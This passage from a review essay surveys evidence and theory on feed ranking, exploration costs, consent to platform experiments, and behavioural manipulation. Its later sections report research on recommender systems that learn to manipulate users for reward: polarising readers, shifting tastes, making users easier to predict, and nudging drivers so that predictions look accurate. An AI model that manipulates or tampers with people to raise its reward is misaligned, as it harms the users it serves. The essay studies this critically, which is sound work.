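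That average combines opposite effects. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic content, those with the personalised feed saw 38 toxic posts in a month, and those with random posts saw about half as many. Among users who had previously seen the least, random delivery raised the number from 10 to 13, so personalisation had been filtering out some toxic posts for them. The users who had seen the most toxic content reduced their use of the platform the most, and they reported spending more time on other apps.

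Kalra concludes that users value personalisation, and a 35% fall is hard to explain otherwise. But a random feed is a very weak baseline, because it uses nothing the platform has learned about a person.

### Re-ranking live feeds

Researchers have recently found ways to test alternative rankings without a platform's permission, using browser extensions that rearrange a feed as it loads. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives with 9,386 Americans, who used an extension on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else received one of the five alternatives. Two promoted posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that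 defied party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to appeal to both parties. The fifth added news from credible outlets.

Averaged over the five, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 (about 19 seconds) on X. The increase on X is small but surprising. If X had already been maximizing active time, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it while also slightly reducing hostility between the parties. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's ranking is not necessarily the best available, even for its own business.

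The surveys detected no benefit to users. Their wellbeing didn't change, and they reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The news and stereotype rankings drove this decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that users may have found unwelcome news or challenges to their beliefs unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced others they cared about. The rankings were designed mainly to reduce polarisation, which can benefit a democracy even if the feed becomes a little worse for its users.

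The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most social media use happens on phones, so its effects on wellbeing may have been too diluted to detect.

### Hiding toxic posts

A simpler intervention hides toxic material without reordering the feed. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 742 people. For six weeks, the researchers hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, which removed about 7% of what these users would have seen. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. Part of the lost time went to other sites, such as Reddit. Users also saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook, so a platform that hid toxic posts would probably lose revenue unless advertisers paid more for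 each advert.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, the researchers tested the revealed-preference assumption that people who use a product less after a change like it less. They measured curiosity and welfare separately. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. To measure welfare, the researchers asked how much people would want to be paid for a future task that involved reading similar posts. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. They wanted about the same amount for a merely profane post as for a clean version, and found the profane one more entertaining.

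Hateful posts may attract clicks from people who would rather not have seen them, while swearing seems to do no harm. The result for hateful posts is the most direct experimental sign that the same content can raise engagement and lower welfare, but the evidence on welfare is only suggestive and comes from a survey task rather than from people's own feeds.

In a later experiment, hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, again hid toxic posts for six weeks, this time for a random group among 664 desktop users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD, and the share of people above a screening threshold for moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The researchers put the welfare cost at about $158 per treated person. People with the filter felt lonelier. They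 also thought less well of their own morality compared with other people's, perhaps because they saw fewer rude strangers to compare themselves with.

It would be odd if hiding some posts did more than twice as much harm as leaving Facebook does good, and the true effect could be a good deal smaller than the estimated 0.15 SD. With 664 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison has a standard error of about 0.08 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can reduce that error, but a result this surprising still needs to be replicated with a larger sample. Until then, it is a good reason not to assume that a feed with less abuse automatically leaves people better off.

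### Adverts, and changes that reach everyone

Tests of ranking also leave out adverts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, hid 82% of the adverts that some of their 1,810 Facebook users would have seen. After six weeks, time on the platform had risen by only 6%, and the payment people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks had not detectably changed. Seeing adverts therefore seems to make users only slightly worse off. However, the experiment left the ranking as it was, so it doesn't establish what Facebook would show people if it did not earn its money from their attention.

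Nearly all these experiments also leave the supply of posts unchanged. Even in India, only 1% of the platform's users received random posts, so creators had no reason to change what they made. If X stopped rewarding anger for everybody, some users would presumably write fewer angry posts. The 2025 filtering experiment provides limited evidence for this. People who saw less toxic material wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Because the experiment had only a few hundred participants, hardly any of that improvement could spread to other people's feeds and then affect what the participants themselves saw, as it would if a platform made the change for all its users.

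## What does exploration cost users, and where does it lead?

Operators experiment on feeds all the time, far more often than academics do. Exploration means trying uncertain options on users, and whether it harms them more than exploitation does depends on how the operator defines the reward.

### A small loss and a large one

Suppose a video app handles a million interactions a day, each with a different person, and has two options to show. Option A is worth 0.6 to a user and option B 0.5. In 5% of interactions the app picks at random, and in the rest it picks whichever option has had the higher average reward so far.

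If the reward reflects what users gain, the app soon settles on A. The random 5% covers 50,000 people, half of whom get B and lose 0.1 each, which reduces users' total welfare by 2,500 units a day.

Now suppose the reward is watch time, and B holds people for longer. The app gives B to the 950,000 people outside the random group and to 25,000 inside it. These 975,000 people lose 97,500 units a day, 39 times as much as before. Exploration now reduces the loss, because the app serves only the 25,000 people who get A by chance well. If the operator stopped exploring, the daily loss would rise to 100,000 units.

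A more sophisticated algorithm would also make things worse. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) describes one that picks between two options at random until their results differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, then sticks with the winner. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret grows at most with the square root of the number of interactions, and no algorithm can beat that rate in the worst case.

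To see what this means for users, let $\Delta$ be the extra reward the operator gets from B, and $d$ the extra welfare a user gets from A. If the algorithm picks A $n$ times in $T$ interactions, its regret is $R_T=\Delta n$. Users lose $d$ each time it picks B, so their total loss is

$$L_T=d\,(T-n)=d\left(T-\frac{R_T}{\Delta}\right)$$

Each unit of regret the algorithm avoids reduces user welfare by $d/\Delta$ units. The table is based on the assumption that both gaps are 0.1 and regret equals the square root of $T$.

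| Interactions | Operator's regret | People who get A | Users' loss | Share of the maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99,000 | 99% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 9,990,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 1 million | 999,900,000 | 99.99% |

As regret per interaction falls towards zero, users' loss per interaction rises towards 0.1. With more than two options, the right-hand side of the equation becomes a lower bound on users' loss. Here $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the operator's best and second-best options, and $d$ is how much worse the operator's best option is for users than their own best. As long as regret grows more slowly than $T$, users' total loss grows in proportion to $T$.

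If A is best by both measures, users' loss is, by the same algebra, $(d/\Delta)R_T$, which a good algorithm keeps small. A regret guarantee thus limits losses on the operator's objective, but it limits users' losses only if that objective ranks the options as users would.

### Who pays when the reward is honest?

Even an operator that wants only to serve its users has to test options on some of them. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example that can be read as a choice between two restaurants. The first restaurant's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its expected quality is 0.5. The second has a 40% chance of being excellent (1) and is otherwise worthless (0), so its expected quality is 0.4. Neither restaurant's quality changes from one visit to the next.

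The first diner picks the first restaurant, which turns out to be worth, say, 0.45. If diners can see all earlier results, nobody will ever try the second restaurant, because it is worth only 0.4 on average. A diner who explored by trying it would lose 0.05 on average. Each later diner would gain 0.22 on average, from the 40% chance of getting 1 instead of 0.45. Ten later diners would together gain 2.2, over forty times the explorer's expected loss, but the explorer would get none of that gain.

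The person who explores typically bears the whole downside, while the benefit spreads over many future users (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019, *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*). *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as an externality (a side effect on someone else) that future users impose on the current one.

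People benefit when others explore for them. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, compare someone who learns alone with a free rider who watches a competent explorer. The lone learner's regret keeps growing with the logarithm of time, while the free rider's stays below a fixed limit. When choosing restaurants, for example, a free rider with the same tastes as the explorer only needs to see how often the explorer visits each one, because a competent explorer ends up going to the best one most. If tastes differ, the free rider needs to know both the explorers' tastes and how much they enjoyed their meals.

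People who read restaurant reviews can choose to let others try new places first. In a ranked feed, the operator decides which users try untested items, and users generally can't tell when they have been chosen.

### Getting people to try the unknown

A restaurant app can recommend a place but cannot make anyone eat there. Its advantage is that it has more information than any single diner. Chakarov and colleagues review research, begun by Kremer and colleagues in 2014, on recommendations that lead people to explore without giving them a reason to ignore the advice. A recommendation is incentive-compatible if a user who understands the app's policy, but has not seen earlier results, expects to do at least as well by following the recommendation as by ignoring it.

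One policy that works for the two restaurants is to recommend the second restaurant to the second diner if the first turned out to be worth 0.8 or less. The diner knows this rule but not the result. Results of 0.8 or less average 0.4, so the second restaurant looks exactly as good as the first, and in the model people follow a recommendation when they are indifferent.

The app recommends the second restaurant to the third diner in two situations. In 32% of cases, the second diner has found it excellent, and the third gains 0.6 on average by going there. In 20% of cases, the first restaurant was worth more than 0.8, so nobody has tried the second, and the third diner loses 0.5 on average. The third diner can't tell which situation applies, but following the recommendation leaves them better off on average. After three diners, both restaurants have been tried, so the app can send everyone else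 to the better one.

The policy is fair on average, but the app sometimes knows that a particular diner will probably lose by following its recommendation. If the first restaurant was worth 0.7, the second diner loses an expected 0.3 by following the recommendation and would have refused if the app had shared the first restaurant's result.

The method also depends on the app controlling what people know. Chakarov and colleagues change the example so that each diner has a 50% chance of privately knowing all earlier results, for instance from talking to friends. If the first restaurant was worth more than 0.4, the informed diners will not try the second. Since the app can't tell who is informed, the only recommendation that suits everyone is the first restaurant, and the second may never get a visitor. They prove that an app can still learn efficiently in this example by sending information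 instead of a recommendation, but that no policy can learn efficiently in other examples with outside information.

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, ask how many untested items a designer should recommend if its only goal is to maximise users' welfare. They use "spam" to mean recommending an item without evidence that it is good, and find that the best policy for users includes some spam.

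For example, a new film might have a 40% chance of being good. Watching it takes time worth 0.5 to a user, and a good film is worth 1 and a bad one nothing, so nobody watches it without a recommendation. The service researches films before release, identifying 10% of the good ones and never mistaking a bad one for a good one. It recommends the film to everyone if it confirms that the film is good, and to one user in six if it doesn't.

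For every 100 users, averaged over many such films, 4 receive a genuine recommendation and 16 receive spam. Six of the 16 spam recommendations are for films that turn out to be good. So 10 of the 20 recommendations are for good films, which is just enough to make a recommended film worth watching. If the service sent any more spam, users would stop following its recommendations. If it recommended every film to everyone, a recommendation would carry no information.

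The 16 people who receive spam lose a total of 2 units. Their viewing reveals good films that the research missed, so the next 100 users gain a total of 3 units. The spam raises total welfare as long as the designer values the next day's users at least two-thirds as much as today's.

In Che and Hörner's full model, the designer sends very little spam just after a release, because users know it has had no time to learn anything. Spam then increases as a genuine recommendation becomes more plausible, and stops when the lack of good news makes the designer too pessimistic. When a service does its own research, as the music streaming company Pandora did by paying musicologists to classify songs, it reduces the need for users to explore and makes its recommendations more credible.

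The need to keep users' trust limits spam only if users are sceptical and can choose whether to follow a recommendation. Che and Hörner note that a platform with many naive users may do best by sending far more spam, and a feed that plays the next video automatically does so without users' agreement. They assume a benevolent designer, which they think is reasonable for services funded by subscriptions or advertising. They concede that a platform paid by advertisers may recommend too much, though it risks driving users away if the content is bad.

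### Uneven burdens

Exploration can also burden some groups more than others. Raghavan and colleagues illustrate this with a navigation app and two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. In the minority, 95% can use only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either. The app tends to send drivers over a bridge it has little data on, as many standard bandit algorithms do.

The majority's trips give the app plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends minority drivers who can use either bridge over the bottom one to learn more. The majority's presence helps these drivers if the bottom bridge is faster, but hurts them if the top one is, because an app used only by the minority would have sent them over the top bridge. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the minority roughly the better of its outcomes with and without the majority.

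Surprisingly, more data can leave people worse off even when one policy would be best for everyone. But the losses in the example are tiny. With a million drivers, only about 2,500 have a choice, and the gap between the bridges is 0.001, so together they can lose at most about 2.5 units. The theorem shows that the problem exists, but not that it is large on real platforms.

Raghavan and colleagues also prove that exploration is sometimes unnecessary. If users and options vary enough, an algorithm that always picks what currently looks best learns almost as fast as any other, because the differences among users already give it the varied data that exploration would provide. The effects of one group on another then nearly vanish. The proof requires random variation in every feature the system uses to predict rewards, and the bridges have none.

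In Immorlica and colleagues' model, no incentive-compatible policy can get certain types of users to try certain options. A vegan, for example, might never follow a recommendation to a steakhouse. When the app can observe people's tastes, more diverse tastes help it learn, because what one group tries can make it possible to persuade another group to explore. When the app can't observe tastes, diversity may make learning harder.

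### How creators respond to a system that learns

The restaurants in these examples never change, but video creators respond to how the system treats them. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2026) that standard learning algorithms can push creators to make worse content, even when the platform's reward is exactly what users gain.

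In their model, the platform picks one creator for each user, and each creator decides how much effort to put into each new piece of content. The platform chooses before it knows how good the new piece is, so today's effort can benefit the creator only through future recommendations. They study versions of two standard algorithms, Hedge and EXP3, which adjust those recommendations according to a learning rate $\eta$ that determines how strongly each result counts. Operators usually make this rate small, or shrink it over time, to keep regret low.

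Suppose effort $p$ costs the creator $p^c$, with $c$ above 1, and being recommended is worth 1. The creator values each round at a fraction $\beta$ of the one before. For Hedge, effort $p$ today raises the creator's chance of being recommended in any later round by at most $\eta p$. Summed over the future, that is worth at most $\eta p\,\beta/(1-\beta)$. The effort pays only if this is at least $p^c$, which means

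$$p\le\left(\eta\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{1/(c-1)}$$

With $\beta=0.9$, $c=2$ and a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, effort is at most about 0.28 after 1,000 rounds and 0.03 after 100,000. In the model, user welfare cannot exceed effort, so it also approaches zero. Hu and colleagues prove a similar limit for EXP3.

The algorithm can have low regret throughout this decline because regret measures how far its choices fall short of the best available creator, given what creators actually made. It doesn't include what they would have made under a different algorithm.

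Hu and colleagues think real platforms are unlikely to use these exact algorithms, but expect the lesson about slow learning to apply more widely. Their model leaves out some reasons creators have to do good work, such as pride or subscribers who seek them out. It also assumes the platform judges new content only by its creator's record, whereas a real system can examine the content itself.

They propose that the platform stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a set standard. With two creators and the numbers above, effort then stays at about 0.67 until the final round. If the standard is too high, creators prefer to put in less effort and accept removal. The proofs for this remedy assume that the platform sees the quality of everything creators make, including work it didn't recommend.

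### What exploration is worth

Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as wasteful and risky in the short term, so an operator that watches only this week's figures might do too little of it. Su, Wang and colleagues at Google tried to measure its longer-term value in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) by experimenting on a short-video platform with billions of users, presumably YouTube Shorts.

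An ordinary A/B test would miss much of the benefit of exploration, because when one group's exploration uncovers a good video, the system can recommend it to the other group too. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos. One group's feed reserved some places for new or little-seen videos, and the other's did not. A video lost its reserved place once it had received a set number of positive responses, and then had to compete on its own.

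Over three months, 48% more videos received over 10,000 further positive responses with exploration than without it, and 54% more received over 10 million, so exploration found future hits as well as niche videos. The gap between the groups widened over time because creators in the exploration group produced more videos that found an audience. This is some evidence against the pessimistic prediction for creators, although the experiment tested reserved places for new videos, not the algorithms in Hu and colleagues' model.

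To test whether users benefit from a larger supply of videos, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell, and the drop grew as the weeks passed. In another test, an algorithm that favoured videos it was uncertain about raised this number over six weeks, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

These results support the view that exploration helps users, but the evidence is indirect. Hiding videos at random differs from failing to discover new ones. The satisfaction measure counts people who use the platform on a given day and are predicted to give favourable survey answers. It is better than watch time, but it also rises when people visit more often.

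The short-term loss from exploration can be very small. In *Online Matching* (2023), a test that explored a pool of roughly ten million recent videos reduced overall engagement by 0.05%.

Some exploration also benefits the person who does it. *Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2022), a conference talk, distinguishes finding an audience for new items from finding new interests for a user. Someone who discovers that they like pottery videos benefits directly. While the diners in the theoretical models come once and leave, most people use a feed repeatedly, so they share in the benefits of other people's exploration as well as the drawbacks.

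Slivkins argues that the company doing the exploring, though often run for profit, would typically have a goal "well-aligned with the social welfare" in this setting. The same judgement appears in the Slivkins textbook on bandits cited earlier. It is plausible for the amount of exploration, since individuals want too little and a company that serves millions of them gains from finding better options. But the alignment is an assumption of the model, in which the company observes and maximises the rewards that users receive. An operator that observes watch time instead may explore just as efficiently and learn which video is hardest to stop watching.

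### Consent

Medical researchers normally need people's consent before trying an uncertain treatment on them. Platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them a test is happening, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, which adds that the risk is usually minimal. Operators test prices and chatbots in the same way, and those tests can affect users more than a change in a button's colour.

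In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues apply three principles of research ethics to systems that experiment automatically. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, so in the video app it matters whether the 50,000 people in the random group agreed to take part. Beneficence means minimising the risk to users, which here depends on how much the half given the worse option can lose. Justice means distributing that risk fairly, so it matters whether the same people keep getting the worse option.

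Bird and colleagues argue that automated experiments carry their own risks and that some common safeguards may not work for them. A committee can review an A/B test before it starts because the two versions and the length of the test are already set. A bandit algorithm has no fixed end and can take in new options every hour, so a committee could review only the rules for what it may try, on whom, and what counts as success.

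The best-known dispute over such experiments concerns a study in which researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for one week (Segelken and Shackford, 2014). People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly more negative words in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The outrage focused on the lack of further consent and third-party ethical review, according to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*.

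Adam Kramer, one of the researchers, said Facebook ran the study because it cared about the site's emotional impact on users and was concerned that seeing friends' negative posts might make people avoid it (*Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment*, The New York Times, 2014). The first reason concerns users' welfare and the second their engagement, and the experiment served both. Users could not have told from their feeds which concern Facebook would act on.

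The anger may also have been partly about randomisation itself. An article in Nautilus contrasts people's muted response to what they would have seen anyway with the outcry when a company randomly assigned people to see much the same thing. Meyer and colleagues (2019), quoted in Collins's *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, tested this idea in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapproved of an experiment to find out which was better.

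Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute this interpretation in *Experimentation Aversion*. They argue that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worse of its two policies. If half the public objects to policy A and the other half to policy B, each policy has 50% support, but everyone objects to part of the experiment. The researchers tested seven of the original paper's nine scenarios, and the aversion disappeared in all seven when they corrected the analysis.

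Meyer's group replied in Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. They found that some people object to an experiment even though they approve of both policies it compares. So the effect seems to exist, but the original comparison of averages was a poor way to measure how common it is.

Someone who would accept either of two policies can still reasonably object to an experiment comparing them, because they may distrust the experimenter's purpose. A patient might accept either of two drugs but refuse a trial designed to find out which one sells better. Meaningful consent to experiments on a feed would therefore have to cover the reward being optimized as well as the random assignment.

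A rule that protected people only from random assignment would miss most of the harm in the video app, because it would cover the 5% of interactions in which the app experiments but leave users with the worse option in the other 95%. It would also remove the best evidence of the problem. Chance alone decides who gets A and who gets B in the random group, so the operator could find out that A was better by asking those 50,000 people a week later whether they were glad they had watched what they did.

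## Can a learning system discover and take advantage of users' weaknesses?

A platform that offers products to many people learns which products make a good first impression but disappoint later. It can then use this knowledge to choose what to offer the next customer. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) examine when this knowledge helps that customer and when it hurts them.

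### Products that look better than they are

In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. A good product is worth 1 to the user in each period and a bad one 0. The user learns which kind it is only from bad news, such as a hidden fee or a broken part. Good products never produce bad news, and ordinary bad ones produce it at a rate γ. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that a feature such as an attractive design or a delayed cost hides the bad news for a while. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average.

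Suppose that out of every 100 products, 50 are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad without gloss. The user knows these proportions but can't tell which product is which, so any product seems worth 0.50, and the platform charges that. The longer the user goes without bad news, the more confident they become, and the platform raises the price to match. If gloss never wears off, only the 25 bad products without gloss are exposed, so the price climbs towards 50/75, or 0.67.

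As long as the platform knows no more than the user, the user breaks even on average, because the price always equals a correct estimate of the product's value. Suppose the platform then studies the purchases and reviews of similar people and learns which products are glossy. It knows that all the glossy products are bad and that 50 of the other 75 are good.

If gloss fades almost at once, the user soon gets bad news about a glossy product and stops buying it, so the platform offers one of the other 75 products instead. The user pays 0.50 for something worth 0.67 on average. If gloss never fades, the user never gets bad news about a glossy product, so it is the safest one for the platform to sell. The user keeps paying a rising price for something worthless.

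The table shows the user's average gain on the first purchase in this example.

| Products on the platform | Gloss fades almost at once | Gloss never fades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| 5 | +0.17 | −0.34 |
| 10 | +0.17 | −0.46 |

A platform with only one product has no choice about which to sell. If it wants to sell a glossy product and has ten to choose from, there is a 94% chance that at least one is glossy.

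Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's knowledge makes users better off on average if gloss fades fast enough and worse off if it lasts long enough. The platform's profit rises in both cases. The working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), sets out more conditions for their result about the number of products. Gloss must last, there must already be enough products, and all of them must look about equally promising to the user at the start.

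How long gloss lasts varies a lot. A shirt that shrinks in its first wash loses its gloss within a week, but an investment fund with hidden fees may keep it for decades. The paper's examples, which include credit cards with delayed costs and beauty adverts timed for moments when people feel vulnerable, illustrate the theory but don't measure how common the problem is.

The results also depend on users not realising what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if suspicious users treated any offer other than the most promising-looking product as manipulation, the platform couldn't use its knowledge at all. That would protect users from lasting gloss, but it would also stop the platform from steering them away from bad products when gloss fades quickly.

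### How a planner can gain by changing its user

In the glossiness model, the platform profits from a user's mistaken beliefs, and the user's tastes stay the same. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive pull of content is fixed too. A system that plans ahead can also profit by changing what the user responds to.

Suppose a feed has two items and a calm user. Item A earns 0.5 clicks per step. Item B earns 0.3, but each time the feed shows it, there is a 20% chance that the user becomes hooked. If that happens, B earns 0.8 clicks per step from then on. The system maximises total clicks with a discount factor of 0.95, so a click one step later counts for 0.95 of a click now.

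Always showing A is worth $0.5/(1-0.95)=10$. A hooked user is worth $0.8/(1-0.95)=16$. The value of always showing B to a calm user, $V_B$, is what B earns now plus the discounted value of the next step:

$$V_B=0.3+0.95\,(0.2\times16+0.8\,V_B)\quad\Rightarrow\quad V_B\approx13.9$$

So the planner picks B. With a discount factor of 0.5, A is worth 1 and B about 0.77, so the planner picks A instead. The choice switches at a discount factor of about 0.77.

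Hooking the user takes five showings of B on average. Each showing loses 0.2 clicks, so the planner gives up about one click in total. It then gains 0.3 clicks per step and recovers the loss within four steps, so it only needs to plan slightly ahead.

Engineers don't have to program in the fact that users can get hooked. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time. If it has a record of recent clicks and, through exploration, has shown B to calm users often enough, it learns that B tends to be followed by more clicks later. The engineers may have only set it to maximize long-term engagement, which sounds more responsible than maximizing immediate clicks.

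The calculation doesn't include the user's welfare. B could be a gambling game or a series of piano lessons that are dull until the user learns to enjoy them. The numbers would be the same, so the planner would pick B in both cases.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines this behaviour precisely. User tampering is "learnable" if a system can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's opinions or tastes. A system "exploits" user tampering if it has learned to recommend something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its recommendations had no effect on users' tastes. In the example, the system would then show A, because B could not hook anyone, so picking B counts as tampering. Offering the piano lessons also counts, so tampering as defined here is not always harmful.

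The structure of the problem makes it possible for a system to learn to tamper, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Researchers have mostly used simulations to find out whether one would.

### What simulated systems learn to do

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a news feed that recommends 30 articles to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, they assumed that each article from the other side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side. They capped this chance at 75%.

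The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. For left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. It then showed mostly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave centrists what they already liked because it couldn't polarise them. The strategy also carried over to types of user not included in training.

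A much cruder system got about as many clicks. It recommended ten articles at random, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a safer one got about as many clicks. It also suggests that an operator would lose few clicks by ruling out the manipulative strategy. The comparison is imperfect, however, because ten random articles would include about three from the other side, so the cruder system polarised users a little by accident.

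*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes gradually move towards whatever they expect the feed to satisfy. A recommender can get more engagement from users whose tastes make their choices more predictable. The paper compares a recommender that maximizes immediate engagement, one that plans for long-term engagement, and one that also plans ahead but is penalized for shifting users' tastes in ways not known to be safe. It also scores the items users chose against their initial tastes and against the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

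| System | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes formed with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planner with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner got the most engagement by moving users towards one set of tastes. By users' original standards, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system pushed tastes in the same direction but less strongly, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it. The penalised planner got 30% less engagement than the unrestricted one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few operators would accept it willingly.

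Both simulations show that ordinary learning methods can find these strategies when they increase the system's reward. They can't show how often the strategies would do so with real people, because the researchers decided how users would respond. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. A change of taste also isn't necessarily harmful. For example, someone who has come to love opera may now choose evenings that they would have disliked when they were younger.

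Simulated users also tend to be passive, but *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing opinions. In the long run, recommendations stop influencing their opinions directly. These users consume less content, but under some conditions they are better off than if they had followed the feed.

### Making users easier to predict

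A system trained only to predict clicks is rewarded for accuracy, whatever people click on. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that it can become more accurate either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. For instance, it might drive away people with varied interests and keep those who always click on the same thing.

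A system that considers only its current prediction would normally not discover a strategy whose benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliably this holds. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses between half a point now and a full point at the next step. Its training counts only the current reward, so it should always take the half point, and simple learners did. The researchers then used population-based training, in which they trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Under this method, the learners often gave up the half point. Those that had done so earlier were collecting full points when the researchers compared scores, so the procedure copied them.

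Even without this selection, one form of Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs, although its discount factor was zero.

They then built a simulated news service in which showing an article increases interest in its topic, and users who see articles they don't care about visit less often. Users' interests and the mix of users shifted under every system. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also sped up both shifts and changed users' interests more overall. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems don't predict well enough to benefit from it.

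A company that sells predictions has a more direct reason to make them come true. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a fictitious platform that wants to sell drivers' risk scores to an insurer. The platform predicts how much each driver in a trial group will use its app while driving over the next week. During that week, it adjusts the number and timing of notifications to push each driver's behavior towards the prediction. It then shows the insurer how accurate its predictions were.

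Suppose the platform predicts that a driver will open the app ten times an hour, but the driver would open it only six times without extra notifications. If the notifications raise that to nine, the error falls from four to one, and the prediction looks better because the driver has become more dangerous. The insurer gains nothing, since it wanted to avoid risky drivers and the scores for drivers outside the trial are no more accurate than before. An insurer that kept checking the scores would notice that they hadn't improved, unless the platform kept pushing all drivers to open the app more often.

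This scheme needs more human involvement than the feed with items A and B, because somebody has to reward the system for matching predictions that are already fixed. Shmueli and Tafti think a team under pressure to impress customers might do this deliberately, short-sightedly or by mistake. They analyze how the method would work but give no evidence that any company uses it.

### How far ahead do deployed systems look?

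One objection is that many real recommenders don't plan ahead. They rank items by the predicted chance of an immediate response, and in the example above, a system with a discount factor below 0.77 would leave the calm user alone. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Pinterest, says that very large recommenders commonly prioritise immediate feedback and that few use reinforcement learning, because it is expensive to introduce and hard to run with hundreds of millions of items.

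The objection is a good reason not to read the simulations as descriptions of today's feeds. But Krueger and colleagues' test shows how selection can bring long-term incentives back into a short-sighted system. If an operator tries many rankings, each optimized only for short-term results, and keeps whichever retained the most users after three months, it is also selecting for delayed effects.

A system can also influence users without planning or a bad objective. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) studies bandit algorithms that maximise exactly what each user gains from the content. Some items provoke visible reactions more often than others, and this affects how quickly an algorithm learns about them. Suppose people react to one video half the time and to an equally good one a tenth of the time. An algorithm that waits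 for ten reactions to each will show the provocative video about 20 times and the quiet one about 100 times. Dai and colleagues prove that other low-regret algorithms have the opposite bias and show an item more often if it gets more reactions. Such an algorithm could fill a feed with controversial posts even though nobody had chosen controversy as a goal.

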